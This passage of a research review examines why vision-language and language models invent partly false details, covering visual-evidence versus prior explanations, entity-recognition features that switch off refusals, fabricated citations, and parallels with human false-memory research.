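Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct the errors. For colours and states, their method answers "yes" only if δ_vis − γ · δ_prior is above zero, with γ chosen in advance. This subtracts the grey-image prior, which is odd for a method meant to show that the prior is not the main problem. The table gives the results for colour, with hit rates and d′ calculated from the published accuracies and shares of "yes" answers.

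| Model | False-yes rate | Hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.8% → 22.2% | 84% → 72% | 1.41 → 1.34 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 31.6% → 15.4% | 84% → 67% | 1.47 → 1.46 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2% → 29.8% | 83% → 67% | 1.01 → 0.98 |

The models accepted far fewer false colours but also rejected many more true ones. Sensitivity (d′) did not improve, so the correction only made them stricter. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' view that the evidence about colour is weak but usually favours the right answer, and that the models answer "yes" too readily. If a prior that varied from question to question had caused many of the errors, removing it should have raised d′.

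The same correction lowered the false-yes rate for states by six to seven points in Qwen and InternVL but did not change it in LLaVA. For materials, it changed nothing in Qwen or InternVL. In LLaVA, it lowered the rate by 7.2 points, but the share of true materials that the model missed rose by 7.1 points.

Contrastive decoding raised the false-yes rate for colour by about four points in each model. Another table in the paper lists no change, but the published accuracies and shares of "yes" answers match the higher rates. Based on the same figures, Qwen's false-yes rate for materials also appears to have risen, from 15.7% to about 21%, although the paper lists it as unchanged.

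Extra training of the image encoder did help with materials. The researchers trained a small set of added weights for each of six material words. In Qwen, the average false-yes rate for those words fell from 38.1% to 23.9%, and the other two models improved by smaller amounts. Qwen's hit rate for materials as a whole stayed at about 71%, so its sensitivity improved. Training only the language layers raised the false-yes rate by about two points. These results are good evidence that many errors about materials start with poor visual processing.

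Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest that useful evidence about materials is present in the middle layers of the network and fades in the last ones. For each word, they divide the average size of the margin by its spread across questions. For words such as "rubber" and "leather", this ratio falls from about 35 at layer 17 of Qwen to below 0.9 at layer 36, the last. But the correct answer to all these questions is "no", and a high ratio shows only that the margin is nearly the same for every question. A layer that favoured "no" by a similar margin every time would have a very high ratio without containing any information about materials.

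A classifier they trained on the vectors at layer 28 provides better support. Its false-yes rate was 10.8 points lower than the model's, and its miss rate for true materials was 5.6 points higher. If those changes apply to Qwen's overall rates for materials, d′ rises from about 1.6 to just over 2. Some information about material therefore reaches layer 28 without affecting the answer as much as it could.

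The quality of the image encoder also affects whether models see an object at all. In *Beyond Language Priors*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that noise, lower resolution or a weaker encoder reduced average accuracy on POPE from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%. Leng and colleagues also used noise, but to argue that the language prior causes errors. Misperception and guessing would both lower accuracy here, because a worse image provides weaker evidence and makes the model rely more on the prior.

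Xu and colleagues' test with a stronger encoder is more useful for distinguishing misperception from guessing because it directly improves the visual evidence. The stronger encoder raised accuracy to 86.4%, removing about one in seven errors.

### Expectations that depend on the image

A blank image can reveal expectations that come from the wording of the question, but not those that arise when the model recognises what is in the picture. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, found strong evidence of the second kind of expectation. They generated 554 pairs of realistic images in which one picture shows something familiar and the other shows it with an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. They asked 16 models to count those parts.

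The models' average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Of the wrong answers on altered images, 77% gave the usual number, which is hard to explain by poor counting alone. People scored 98.9% on the normal images and 97.5% on the altered ones. These are majority votes among 25 people per image, so a typical individual probably did somewhat worse, but the parts were clearly visible. Recent commercial models had the same problem. For example, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 got 96.9% of the normal images right but only 47.5% of the altered ones.

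Replacing the name of the subject in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference, so the model must have recognised the subject from the image. In Zhang and colleagues' test, an expectation that comes from recognising the subject would appear only in δ_vis, which they treat as the visual signal, and not in the grey-image margin. Their results therefore rule out a strong effect of the question's wording, but not of recognition.

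Models were especially likely to overlook missing parts. When the image had fewer parts than usual, they gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of cases, compared with 22% to 36% when it had extra parts. When a leg is missing, there is nothing to see where it would normally be.

Alzahrani and colleagues argue that the models had some of the evidence they needed but did not use it enough. In two models, they measured attention, which controls how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. Correct answers came with more attention to the relevant parts of the image. Increasing that attention raised average accuracy by 3.3 points across 14 models. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised it by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some images had been altered.

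These changes support the explanation, but they are small compared with a 42-point gap. The gain from attention is also a best case, because the researchers kept the best of 12 settings for each model. Most of the gap could come from expectations that these methods fail to suppress, or from evidence that the models never extracted.

The effect is much weaker for colours that are easy to see. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured objects on white backgrounds, making a strawberry blue, for example, and asked three models what colour "this" object was. Accuracy was between 82% and 84%, only 0.3 to 4.2 points lower than with the usual colours. Most errors were disagreements over similar shades, such as gold and orange.

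The image could even override correct general knowledge. When the question was what colour *most* strawberries are, the same altered pictures reduced accuracy to between 38% and 47%. A prior in favour of red therefore doesn't always determine the answer. A single object on a white background gives strong evidence of its colour, whereas counting ears or legs requires finding each one and distinguishing it from the others.

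### Expectations that come from the text

A question can also suggest a false detail. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) asked models about details of plausible but absent objects, such as the logo on a baseball cap when the batter in the picture wore no cap. Qwen2-VL-7B correctly answered no 86.8% of the time when asked directly whether a plausible but absent object was present, but rejected the false assumption only 59.3% of the time when the question took the object for granted. For Molmo-7B-D, the figures were 61.2% and 29.1%.

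When a model describes the logo on a cap that isn't in the picture, it must have guessed the logo or borrowed it from something else in the picture. Such cases fall outside partial confabulation because the object itself is false, but they show how readily a model supplies a detail when asked for one.

False counts in a prompt have a similar effect, as Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues showed in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Models asked to describe four waterlilies in a picture of three often corrected the number. They followed the prompt more often when there were more objects and counting was harder, which fits the idea that a prior matters most when the visual evidence is weak. Switching off a small set of attention heads reduced these errors by at least 40% in the three models studied.

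### Errors in longer descriptions

A model's earlier words can also create expectations. Once a description has mentioned a kitchen, a kettle and a table, the word "chairs" becomes more likely. *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models rely more on their own text and less on the image as a description gets longer.

Researchers asked LLaVA-NeXT for very detailed captions, and human annotators marked which objects the model had invented. The researchers then tested two ways of detecting those objects. One used the probability the model gave the object's name when it wrote the caption. The other used how often the object appeared in 40 captions of the same image. After the 192nd token, neither method could distinguish invented objects from real ones.

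A third method was to show the model the image and ask separately whether each object in its caption was in the photograph. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a method rates an invented object as more suspicious than a real one, so 50% is no better than guessing. It was 57.5% for the probability method, 73.5% for repeated captions and 81.4% for separate questions. So in many cases the model had enough visual evidence to flag an object it had just described.

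This supports the idea only indirectly, since the 81.4% covers objects from all parts of the captions. The experiment also doesn't show that a larger share of later claims is wrong. Longer descriptions contain more errors anyway, because they make more claims. Models may also mention large, obvious things first and small background details later, in which case the visual evidence would weaken as the text gets longer. To separate these causes, researchers could have a model describe the same object early in one caption and late in another.

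Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PostAlign*, removed the image. Across 500 photographs, 89.2% of the invented words also appeared without the image. They take this as evidence that language causes the errors. Judging that figure requires knowing how many of the *correct* words also appeared, because common words such as "table" and "person" are likely with or without a picture, whether or not they are right.

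Wu and colleagues also give an example in which the correct word, "vase", lost probability after the 25th layer, and the wrong word, "bottle", became likely around the 30th. The network seems to have had evidence for the right word but not used it. They attribute the shift to the language prior, but the changing probabilities don't show what caused it.

### Right attribute, wrong object

Some wrong details are binding errors, in which a model detects a real attribute but attaches it to the wrong thing. These are neither guesses nor failures to detect a feature. If a photograph shows a red car and a blue van, a model might write "a blue car" because it has detected both colours and both vehicles but mixed up which colour belongs to which vehicle. Psychologists have found similar errors in people, called illusory conjunctions.

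The binding problem is the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong to which object when a system represents several at once. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) use it to explain the limits of vision-language models. It could explain why MiniGPT-4 mistakenly put the small aeroplane on the runway, where the larger one was.

Neither of the two main explanations covers such an error well. The colour or position comes from another object in the image, so it need not match any prior, and the evidence for it may be strong. Contrastive decoding is unlikely to help, because it favours whatever the clear image supports more than the noisy one does, including the blue of the van.

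The grey-image test cannot identify binding errors either. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether the car is blue, δ_vis is positive whether the model misjudged the car's colour or assigned the van's colour to it. Researchers could separate the two by comparing the false-yes rate for wrong colours that appear elsewhere in the photograph with the rate for equally common wrong colours that don't. A higher rate for the first group would be evidence of binding errors.

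### Which explanation fits which detail

The case that errors come from weak visual evidence is strongest for materials, because the grey-image prior does not predict which material words models get wrong, and training the image encoder improved sensitivity. Many colour errors in ordinary photographs also seem to come from weak evidence, combined with a tendency to answer "yes". The prior probably has some influence on which wrong colour a model accepts, but it has little effect when the true colour is obvious.

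When models miscount the parts of a familiar object, expectation explains the error better than misperception does, because most wrong answers give the usual number. The expectation seems to come from recognising the object in the image, so a blank image is a poor test for it. A false detail in the user's question can have a similar effect, especially when the parts are hard to count.

Relations between objects are harder to explain. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of five models that contribute to false claims about which objects are present. They added noise to the image vectors, restored one component at a time to its normal state and measured how the answer changed. Weakening the components most involved in wrong answers reduced these errors by 40% to 76% on the POPE benchmark.

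The same change reduced relation errors by 36% to 47% in three of the five models. For attributes, only two models improved noticeably, by 17% and 23%. If weakening these components had just made the models say "no" more often, attribute errors should have fallen as well. The result suggests that relation errors have more causes in common with invented objects than attribute errors do.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues suggest that expectations about what usually goes together cause many relation errors, while imprecise visual features cause attribute errors. Their experiment shows which components matter, but not that those components carry a language prior. Position errors could also be binding errors, and the experiment does not distinguish the two.

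## Why does recognising something lead a model to add facts about it?

Language models often invent facts about people, places and works that they have identified correctly. They do this even in text-only conversations, where the errors cannot come from an image. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous image classification paper that he did not write. When asked about a less well-known researcher, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

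Models may have an internal signal for whether a name is familiar. A familiar name would then make a model more likely to answer, even if it lacks the fact the user wants.

### Signals for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in three small open models: Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, with more than 7,000 entities of each type. They classed an entity as known to a model if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They left out the cases in between.

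They looked for the signals with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal vectors into simpler parts. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a vector x. The autoencoder approximates this vector as

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b,

where each d is a fixed direction, each a is a number for how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant vector. Training penalises both errors in the approximation and the number of a's above zero, so only a few directions are active for any one token. Researchers call these directions features, and they can often work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

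For every feature, Ferrando and colleagues calculated a separation score from its activity on the last token of each name:

score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

They then chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four entity types, so that it had to work for players, films, cities and songs. They found a feature for unknown entities the same way, but reversed the subtraction. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activates the known-entity feature, while the made-up "Turquoise Submarine" activates the unknown-entity feature.

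Neither feature is fully reliable. Among 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity feature was active for only 53% in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama. The known-entity feature was active for 22% in Gemma 2 9B. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data for other reasons, but the models seem to mistake new names for familiar ones fairly often.

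To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers steered the models, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the vector while the model runs:

x_new = x + αd

They asked the chat version of each model 100 questions about unknown entities, and compared the effect of adding the unknown-entity direction with that of adding random features. Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. It also made the model refuse to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer use this direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the other two models.

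Steering in the opposite direction worked less well. When asked about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, the unmodified model refused to answer, but turning up the known-entity feature made it invent an answer. Over all 100 questions, however, doing this reduced Gemma 2 2B's refusals only slightly and Llama's not at all. The evidence that a familiarity signal causes inventions comes mostly from single examples, while there is good evidence that an unfamiliarity signal can cause refusals.

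The steering was also very strong. In the Gemma models, the added vector was about twice as long as the vectors it was added to. The results were not always consistent. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma 2 2B invented the answer "Berlin". With α at 400, it replied that it could not find any information about him. With α at 500, it called him a professional soccer player, although the dataset contains basketball players.

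The features also seem to affect how models retrieve facts. Some attention heads in Gemma 2 2B copy information about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced that attention even for known names, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. In Gemma 2 9B, the main unknown-entity feature had no such effect in nine of ten comparisons with random features.

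### A refusal that recognition switches off

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, refusing to answer seems to be the default. Its internal features suggest the following steps:

1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates features that represent being unable to answer.
2. A person's name activates features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the first group.
3. If the name is familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress both groups.
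4. The model then gives the answer that its other features favour, such as "basketball".

When asked which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, the model apologised and said it could not find a record of a sports figure by that name. When researchers activated the known-answer features, it named a seemingly random sport instead. It also guessed without this intervention when given an unfinished sentence outside a conversation, completing "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". This fits the idea that training on ordinary text teaches a model to guess, and that later training as an assistant adds the refusal.

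The known-entity features were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused to name a paper. So it seems to have answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, not because it could recall one of his papers. If recognising a subject can switch off refusal for every question about it, partial confabulation is likely.

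This account relies on a small number of prompts in one model. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was also not enough to make the model refuse to name Jordan's sport, so the features are probably only part of the mechanism.

Models also have some information about whether a particular answer is likely to be right. In an older chat model, Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature linked to uncertainty that was more active before wrong answers. If one right and one wrong answer were compared, the feature would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time. This is better than chance, but using the feature to screen answers would still miss many wrong ones.

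### False facts about famous subjects

A later study supports part of the recognition account but also shows its limits. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) put 12,293 factual questions to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then divided the wrong answers by whether the model had relied on what it had learned about the subject.

To measure this, they blocked attention from the subject's name to the rest of the prompt and recorded how much the next-token probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. An example is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears alongside his name. They classed an error as unassociated if the change was smaller, as when a model guesses a birthplace for someone it has no information about.

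Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated, but the share depended heavily on how well known the subject was. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among those with the most views, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up about 29% of the mistakes. The true share may be higher because the threshold is strict. It is the average for correct answers, so many correct answers must also fall below it.

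Unassociated errors were easier to detect than associated ones. Methods that read a model's internal state or confidence separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an area under the ROC curve of 86% to 93% for Llama. For associated errors the range was 48% to 69%, where 50% is chance. Similarly, a model trained to refuse learned to refuse 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

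These results support the idea that models process familiar and unfamiliar subjects differently. They also suggest that a better signal for unknown names would still leave many false details about famous people, because a model's internal processing looks much the same whether it is recalling a true fact about Obama or producing a false one.

### References that are partly real

References in academic papers are a useful test case because we can check each part separately. A model can give the right title but the wrong authors, or attribute a nonexistent paper to real researchers.

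Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 false references that the AI-detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Of these, 31% were partly false: 27% mixed real and invented elements, and 4% had a valid identifier, such as a working link, that led to a different paper. Ansari classed another 66% as wholly invented. The remaining 3% were unfinished templates or plausible titles that did not exist.

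One of the partly false references gave the real title of a paper on reasoning tests but left out two of its authors, added someone who had not worked on it and named the wrong conference. This is partial confabulation in the strict sense, because the paper exists and the details are wrong. In another reference, the listed authors had published a paper together in 2020, but the title, volume and page numbers were wrong.

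These percentages describe false references that authors and reviewers had missed, so they do not show how often models produce such references. Ansari alone classified them, and the categories overlap. References classed as wholly invented were supposed to have no real elements, but some apparently had working links to unrelated papers. The share of partly false references could therefore be higher than 31%.

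*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gives a very different breakdown of model-generated references that an automatic search could not verify. It classed 31% as corrupted versions of real titles and only 6% as complete fabrications. Another 58.3% were probably real papers that narrowly failed the matching test, and may not have been errors. The method compared only titles, so a made-up title could be classed as corrupted just because it shared common technical words with a real one.

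Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references and compared the share with no matching title before and after language models came into wide use. By August 2025, the increase was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive of social science preprints. These figures leave out references with a real title but false details, and they include references that combine a made-up title with real authors, so they do not separate partial from complete fabrication.

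When a made-up reference named real researchers, they had published 68.8% more papers than those named in comparable real references. This would be expected if familiar names encourage a model to answer, as in the Karpathy example. But famous names also appear more often in training text, so a model would tend to produce them even without a recognition signal. The audit cannot separate these explanations. The names in made-up references were also less likely than usual to belong to any known researcher.

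### Missing facts and unused facts

When a model gives a wrong answer about something it recognises, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to use it. Kim and colleagues test for this by rephrasing the question without adding hints. They class the error as a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly at least once, as expressed uncertainty if it is never right but expresses doubt at least once, and as a confabulation if it does neither.

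They applied this test to trivia and other factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had initially answered wrongly. They ran it once with instructions that asked only for an answer, and once with an added instruction inviting the model to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. The table shows the share of wrong answers in each class, using ten rephrasings:

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
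|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| "I don't know" also allowed | 4% | 64% | 32% |

With the extra instruction, the models expressed uncertainty on most of the questions where they had confabulated. They could evidently express doubt about many of these questions but did not do so unprompted, perhaps partly because common scoring rules reward guessing. The change looks larger than it would in normal use, though, because expressing doubt in just one version of a question moves that question to the third class.

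The large share of semantic illusions suggests that models often have the fact but fail to use it. But the typical semantic illusion became a correct answer in only four or five of 30 rephrasings, and some of those correct answers could have been lucky guesses. With a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each independent attempt, a model would have a 79% chance of being right at least once in 30.

Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge, because trying more rephrasings can only lower it. The rate could underestimate the number of facts that were never stored if the model guesses some of them correctly, or overestimate it if no rephrasing retrieves some of the facts that are stored.

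The distinction helps predict which remedies will work. With the answer-only instructions, methods based on a model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations.

The Karpathy error could belong to either class. Asking the model for a paper in many different ways would show whether it could name a real one.

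### Does the explanation extend to images?

Vision-language models also get facts wrong about things they recognise. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model shown a photograph of a pale tussock moth, a species native to Asia and Europe. The model confirmed the species when asked, but said it was native to the East Coast of North America.

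They tested four open models and counted an entity as recognised if the model said "yes" to the correct name and "no" to three wrong ones. When a model recognised an entity but answered the question about it wrongly, they asked again with the name included in the question. The table gives the range across the four models:

| Outcome | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings | Animals and plants |
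|---|---|---|
| Entity not recognised | 9–23% | 6–26% |
| Entity recognised, answer wrong even with the name | 37–38% | 51–64% |
| Entity recognised, answer right only with the name | 14–21% | 13–21% |

Most of the errors therefore came after recognition, and in most of those cases giving the model the name did not help. In the others, the model had the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture. The questions were harder than usual because the researchers had removed any that one of the models could answer with a blank image. The recognition test was also fairly easy, since confirming a name takes less knowledge than supplying it.

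This is direct evidence that models give wrong facts about things they recognise in images, but not that recognition causes them to answer. Any incorrect reply counted as an error, so the results don't separate refusals from invented facts. A better test would compare models' refusal rates for entities they recognise and entities they don't.

Models also retrieve facts less well from pictures than from names. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) reports that the accuracy of seven models fell by over 50% when they were given a picture of an entity instead of its name. Vo and colleagues cite two earlier studies which suggest this happens because a model identifies a pictured entity in layers too late for the usual retrieval of facts. A model might then recognise a building and be ready to answer, but be unable to retrieve what it has stored about the building's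 history.

The default refusal may not carry over to images. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models that answer confidently and wrongly about rare species and complex medical images. Under the default-refusal account, a model should decline to answer when the subject is unfamiliar. Perhaps models learn to refuse mainly from text, and an unfamiliar picture does not trigger the refusal as an unfamiliar name does.

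In *Dr. No*, which reports the closest steering experiment, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.6 multiple-choice questions with an "Unanswerable" option. They looked for features that were more active when the model correctly chose that option, and others that were more active when it correctly answered. Strengthening three of the first kind and weakening three of the second improved the balance between answering and refusing on a separate set of questions. This helped most when the question did not fit the image, and less when it did fit but the correct answer was missing from the options.

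Features in a vision-language model can therefore control whether it answers, as they do in text-only models. But Hasanov and colleagues did not look for known-entity features, so their experiment does not show that recognising something in a picture switches off a refusal. To test that, researchers could find the features that respond to familiar names, check whether photographs of the same people and places activate them, and steer those features while the model answers questions about the photographs.

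Even if that test succeeded, the account would explain only some of the details that models invent. A model has little reason to refuse a request to describe a photograph, and it could not have learned the colour of a stranger's jacket in advance. If it gets the colour wrong, weak visual evidence is a more likely cause. Recognition matters more for details that depend on identifying the subject, such as where a moth lives or when a landmark was built.

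## How do people come to report details they never saw?

People also add invented details to things they have seen. *And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993), a master's thesis on eyewitness memory, describes a US Air Force investigation in which people estimated a vehicle's speed at 50 miles an hour when it was travelling at 12. By 1909, the psychologist Guy Whipple had noticed that witnesses were especially unreliable about speeds, heights, weights and colours.

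Psychologists attribute such details largely to reconstruction, in which people rebuild a memory from fragments and general knowledge instead of replaying a stored record. To explain why people believe the result, psychologists study source monitoring, the process of judging where remembered information came from.

### Judging where a memory came from

Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published a theory in 1981 of reality monitoring, the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what their own mind produced, such as a thought or a dream. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out a wider framework, which also covers judgements such as which of two people said something. For example, according to an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*, people might be unsure whether they took their medicine or only thought about taking it, and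 a witness might be unsure whether she saw a knife or heard about it later.

In the source monitoring framework, people infer the source of a memory from its qualities, because the memory has no label recording where it came from. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail, such as colours and sounds, and more information about time and place. Memories of imagined things tend to contain more traces of mental work, such as the effort of picturing something. These differences hold only on average, so people can mistake a vivid image that came to mind easily for something they saw.

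Two experiments that Nuest describes support this idea. In a 1979 experiment, Johnson and others showed people each picture two, five or eight times and asked them to imagine it two, five or eight times. The participants then estimated how often they had seen each one. People with vivid mental imagery were worse at separating what they had seen from what they had imagined. In a 1988 experiment, people imagined words in their own voice or in another person's, then judged which words that person had really spoken. They did better if they had imagined the words in their own voice, which is less like the other person's actual speech.

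The theory is a verbal one, but it can take the same form as the equation for yes/no questions about images. Let q stand for the qualities of a memory:

log [P(seen | q) / P(imagined | q)] = log [P(q | seen) / P(q | imagined)] + log [P(seen) / P(imagined)]

Suppose that 60% of a person's memories of objects they saw include a clear colour, but only 15% of their memories of imagined objects do. If the two kinds of memory are equally common, a remembered object with a clear colour has an 80% chance of being one the person saw. Two people with the same memory can still give different reports if they use different decision rules. Someone who accepts any chance above 50% will report the object as seen, while someone who requires 90% will not.

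Johnson and colleagues also distinguish quick judgements from slower ones. In a quick judgement, a person accepts a memory because it is vivid or familiar enough. In a slower one, the person looks for further evidence, such as what happened just before, or considers whether the event is plausible. People are more likely to judge quickly when they are distracted, short of time or have no particular reason to care about the source.

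Experiments on timing fit this account. Researchers had people look at some pictures and imagine others, then made them answer questions at a signal to measure how accuracy grew over time. People could tell old items from new ones before they could tell seen items from imagined ones. So for a short time an item is familiar but its source is unclear, and anyone who answers then can rely only on familiarity.

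In the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, Johnson writes that people use general knowledge to understand whatever happens to them, which risks adding things that did not happen, yet their memories are mostly usable. This research, she explains, tries to answer the question "What keeps us from careening into a dysfunctional land of fabrication?" Her answer is reality monitoring, and *Individual and Cultural Reality Monitoring* accordingly treats distorted memories as a possible by-product of a process that normally works.

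### Objects that belong in the scene

In the best-known demonstration that people reconstruct their memories of places, Brewer and Treyens (1981) asked students to wait in what looked like a graduate student's office. After 35 seconds, they took the students to another room and unexpectedly asked what had been in the office. The office had ordinary things in it, such as a desk and a chair, and odd ones, such as a skull, but no books.

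Of the 30 students who wrote down what they remembered, 29 mentioned the desk and chair, eight mentioned the skull, and nine mentioned books, though there were none. Books were a plausible addition because nearly every academic's office has some. This 30% rate is for one object that people strongly expect, so it is a poor guide to how often people invent objects in general.

The desk and chair are also weaker evidence of memory than they seem, because a student who had forgotten the room entirely could have guessed them. Expectation increases both correct and false reports, and only the reports of books that weren't there show how much of a report may come from general knowledge.

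A written list does not show whether the nine students remembered seeing books or just assumed there must have been some. Lampinen, Copeland and Neuschatz (2001), in *Recollections of things schematic*, used a similar office to study what remembering such objects feels like. Only some of their participants knew that a memory test would follow. Across this line of research, people are more likely to falsely recollect objects that fit a scene than objects that don't, and they remember the odd objects more easily.

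Source monitoring may explain why people falsely remember ordinary objects more often than unusual ones. When an ordinary object comes to mind, people have little reason to question it and do not expect to remember much about it. If a skull comes to mind without any detail, they may reason that they would remember it better if they had seen it, and reject the memory.

### Words that were never on the list

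Word lists can produce false memories much more often. The psychologist James Deese devised the method in 1959, and Roediger and McDermott revived it in 1995, so it is called the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) procedure. Participants hear a list of words, such as "bed, rest, awake", that are all associated with a missing word, here "sleep".

In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, which used 12-word lists, participants recalled the missing word 40% of the time. In a second experiment, with 15-word lists, they recalled it 55% of the time, slightly more often than they recalled the words they had heard in the middle of the lists.

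The researchers then gave a recognition test. They asked participants to say of each word they recognised whether they remembered the moment of hearing it or just knew that it had been on the list. The table gives the results for lists that participants had already tried to recall:

| Type of word | Recognised as old | "Remembered" |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the list | 79% | 57% |
| Missing words | 81% | 58% |

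Participants said "yes" to unrelated words from lists they had not heard only 11% of the time. They were therefore good at rejecting random words but could not tell the missing word from the words they had heard. They also reported remembering hearing it, which suggests that many of them were not just making a reasonable guess. Recalling the list before the test contributed to these false memories. When participants had done arithmetic instead, they said "yes" to 72% of the missing words and said they remembered hearing 38%.

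Some lists cause far more false recall than others. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 of them in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*. Some, such as the list for "window", led 60% or more of participants to recall the missing word, while the list for "king" did so for only about 10%. The high rates above therefore depend on lists that the researchers chose because they were likely to cause errors.

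Some researchers have suggested that response bias explains part of the effect, because people may notice that a word fits the theme of a list and apply a more lenient standard to it. If so, a warning should reduce the errors. Gallo, Roediger and McDermott (2001) told some participants how the lists worked after they had heard them but before the recognition test, and they still wrongly recognised the missing words at a high rate. So a deliberate change of standard can't be the main cause, although people may also relax their standard without noticing.

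The usual source-monitoring explanation is that the word "sleep" comes to mind, perhaps several times, while a person listens to the list. Later the person remembers the word but mistakes the thought for something heard. Because the thought came without effort, it left few traces of mental work that could identify it as a thought.

### Real parts in the wrong combination

People can also remember the parts of an experience correctly but combine them wrongly, which psychologists call a conjunction error. For example, someone who has studied the words "blackmail" and "jailbird" may later claim to have seen "blackbird".

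Reinitz, Lammers and Cochran (1992) found that people sometimes mistake new combinations of studied parts for items they studied. This happened with nonsense words, sentences and drawings of faces. Participants were most likely to say they had studied a face when they had, less likely when it combined features from two studied faces, and least likely when some of its features were new. This ordering suggests that people store both the features and how they go together, and can forget how they go together while still remembering the features.

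Attention helps people remember which features went together. In a later experiment, Reinitz, Morrissey and Demb (1994) had some participants study faces while doing another task. These participants said they had seen recombined faces about as often as they said so of faces they had actually studied. They remembered the features but not enough information to tell which face each one belonged to.

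General knowledge can affect memory for a combination, such as an object and its location, just as it affects memory for a single object. In one set of experiments, people saw a kitchen in which a pan stood on a stool. They were later more likely to accept the pan's position as the original one if they saw it on the stove than if they saw it on the floor. In a recall test, people remembered objects from unexpected places better than objects from ordinary places. But when they put the unexpectedly placed objects back into the scene, they tended to move them to where they usually belong.

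The kitchen example is the closest human parallel to partial confabulation described here, because people correctly report that an object was there but get its location wrong. It also shows that people can remember an object better but its location less accurately. The pan's odd position drew attention to it and made it easier to remember, but its usual position still competed with the remembered one.

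### Answers that people know they invented

In the experiments described so far, participants had no reason to suspect that a detail was false. Ackil and Zaragoza (1998) tested whether people would come to believe details they had knowingly made up. Children in the first, third and fourth grades and college students watched part of a film. An interviewer then asked them about events that were not in it and made them answer even if they objected, whereas in ordinary conversation they could have declined or given a vaguer answer.

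A week later, participants of all ages claimed to have seen some of the things they had invented, the younger children more often than the adults. This is evidence against the view that false memories come only from misleading information, because the participants had supplied the false details themselves.

In *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001), Zaragoza and others then studied how an interviewer's reaction affects such memories. In one scene, a man fell off a chair but did not bleed, and the interviewer asked where he was bleeding. The interviewer confirmed some of the invented answers as correct and responded to others with a neutral "O.K." Within a week, adults developed false memories of the invented details, more often when the interviewer had confirmed them. Confirmation also made the adults more confident in these memories and more likely to report the details without prompting one to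 two months later.

People take longer to accept a whole invented event. In one experiment, participants had to make up extended scenes with people, places and actions they had never seen. They resisted strongly, and few had false memories a week later. After eight weeks, however, they freely reported the invented events nearly 50% of the time, including events they had correctly and publicly rejected at the one-week test.

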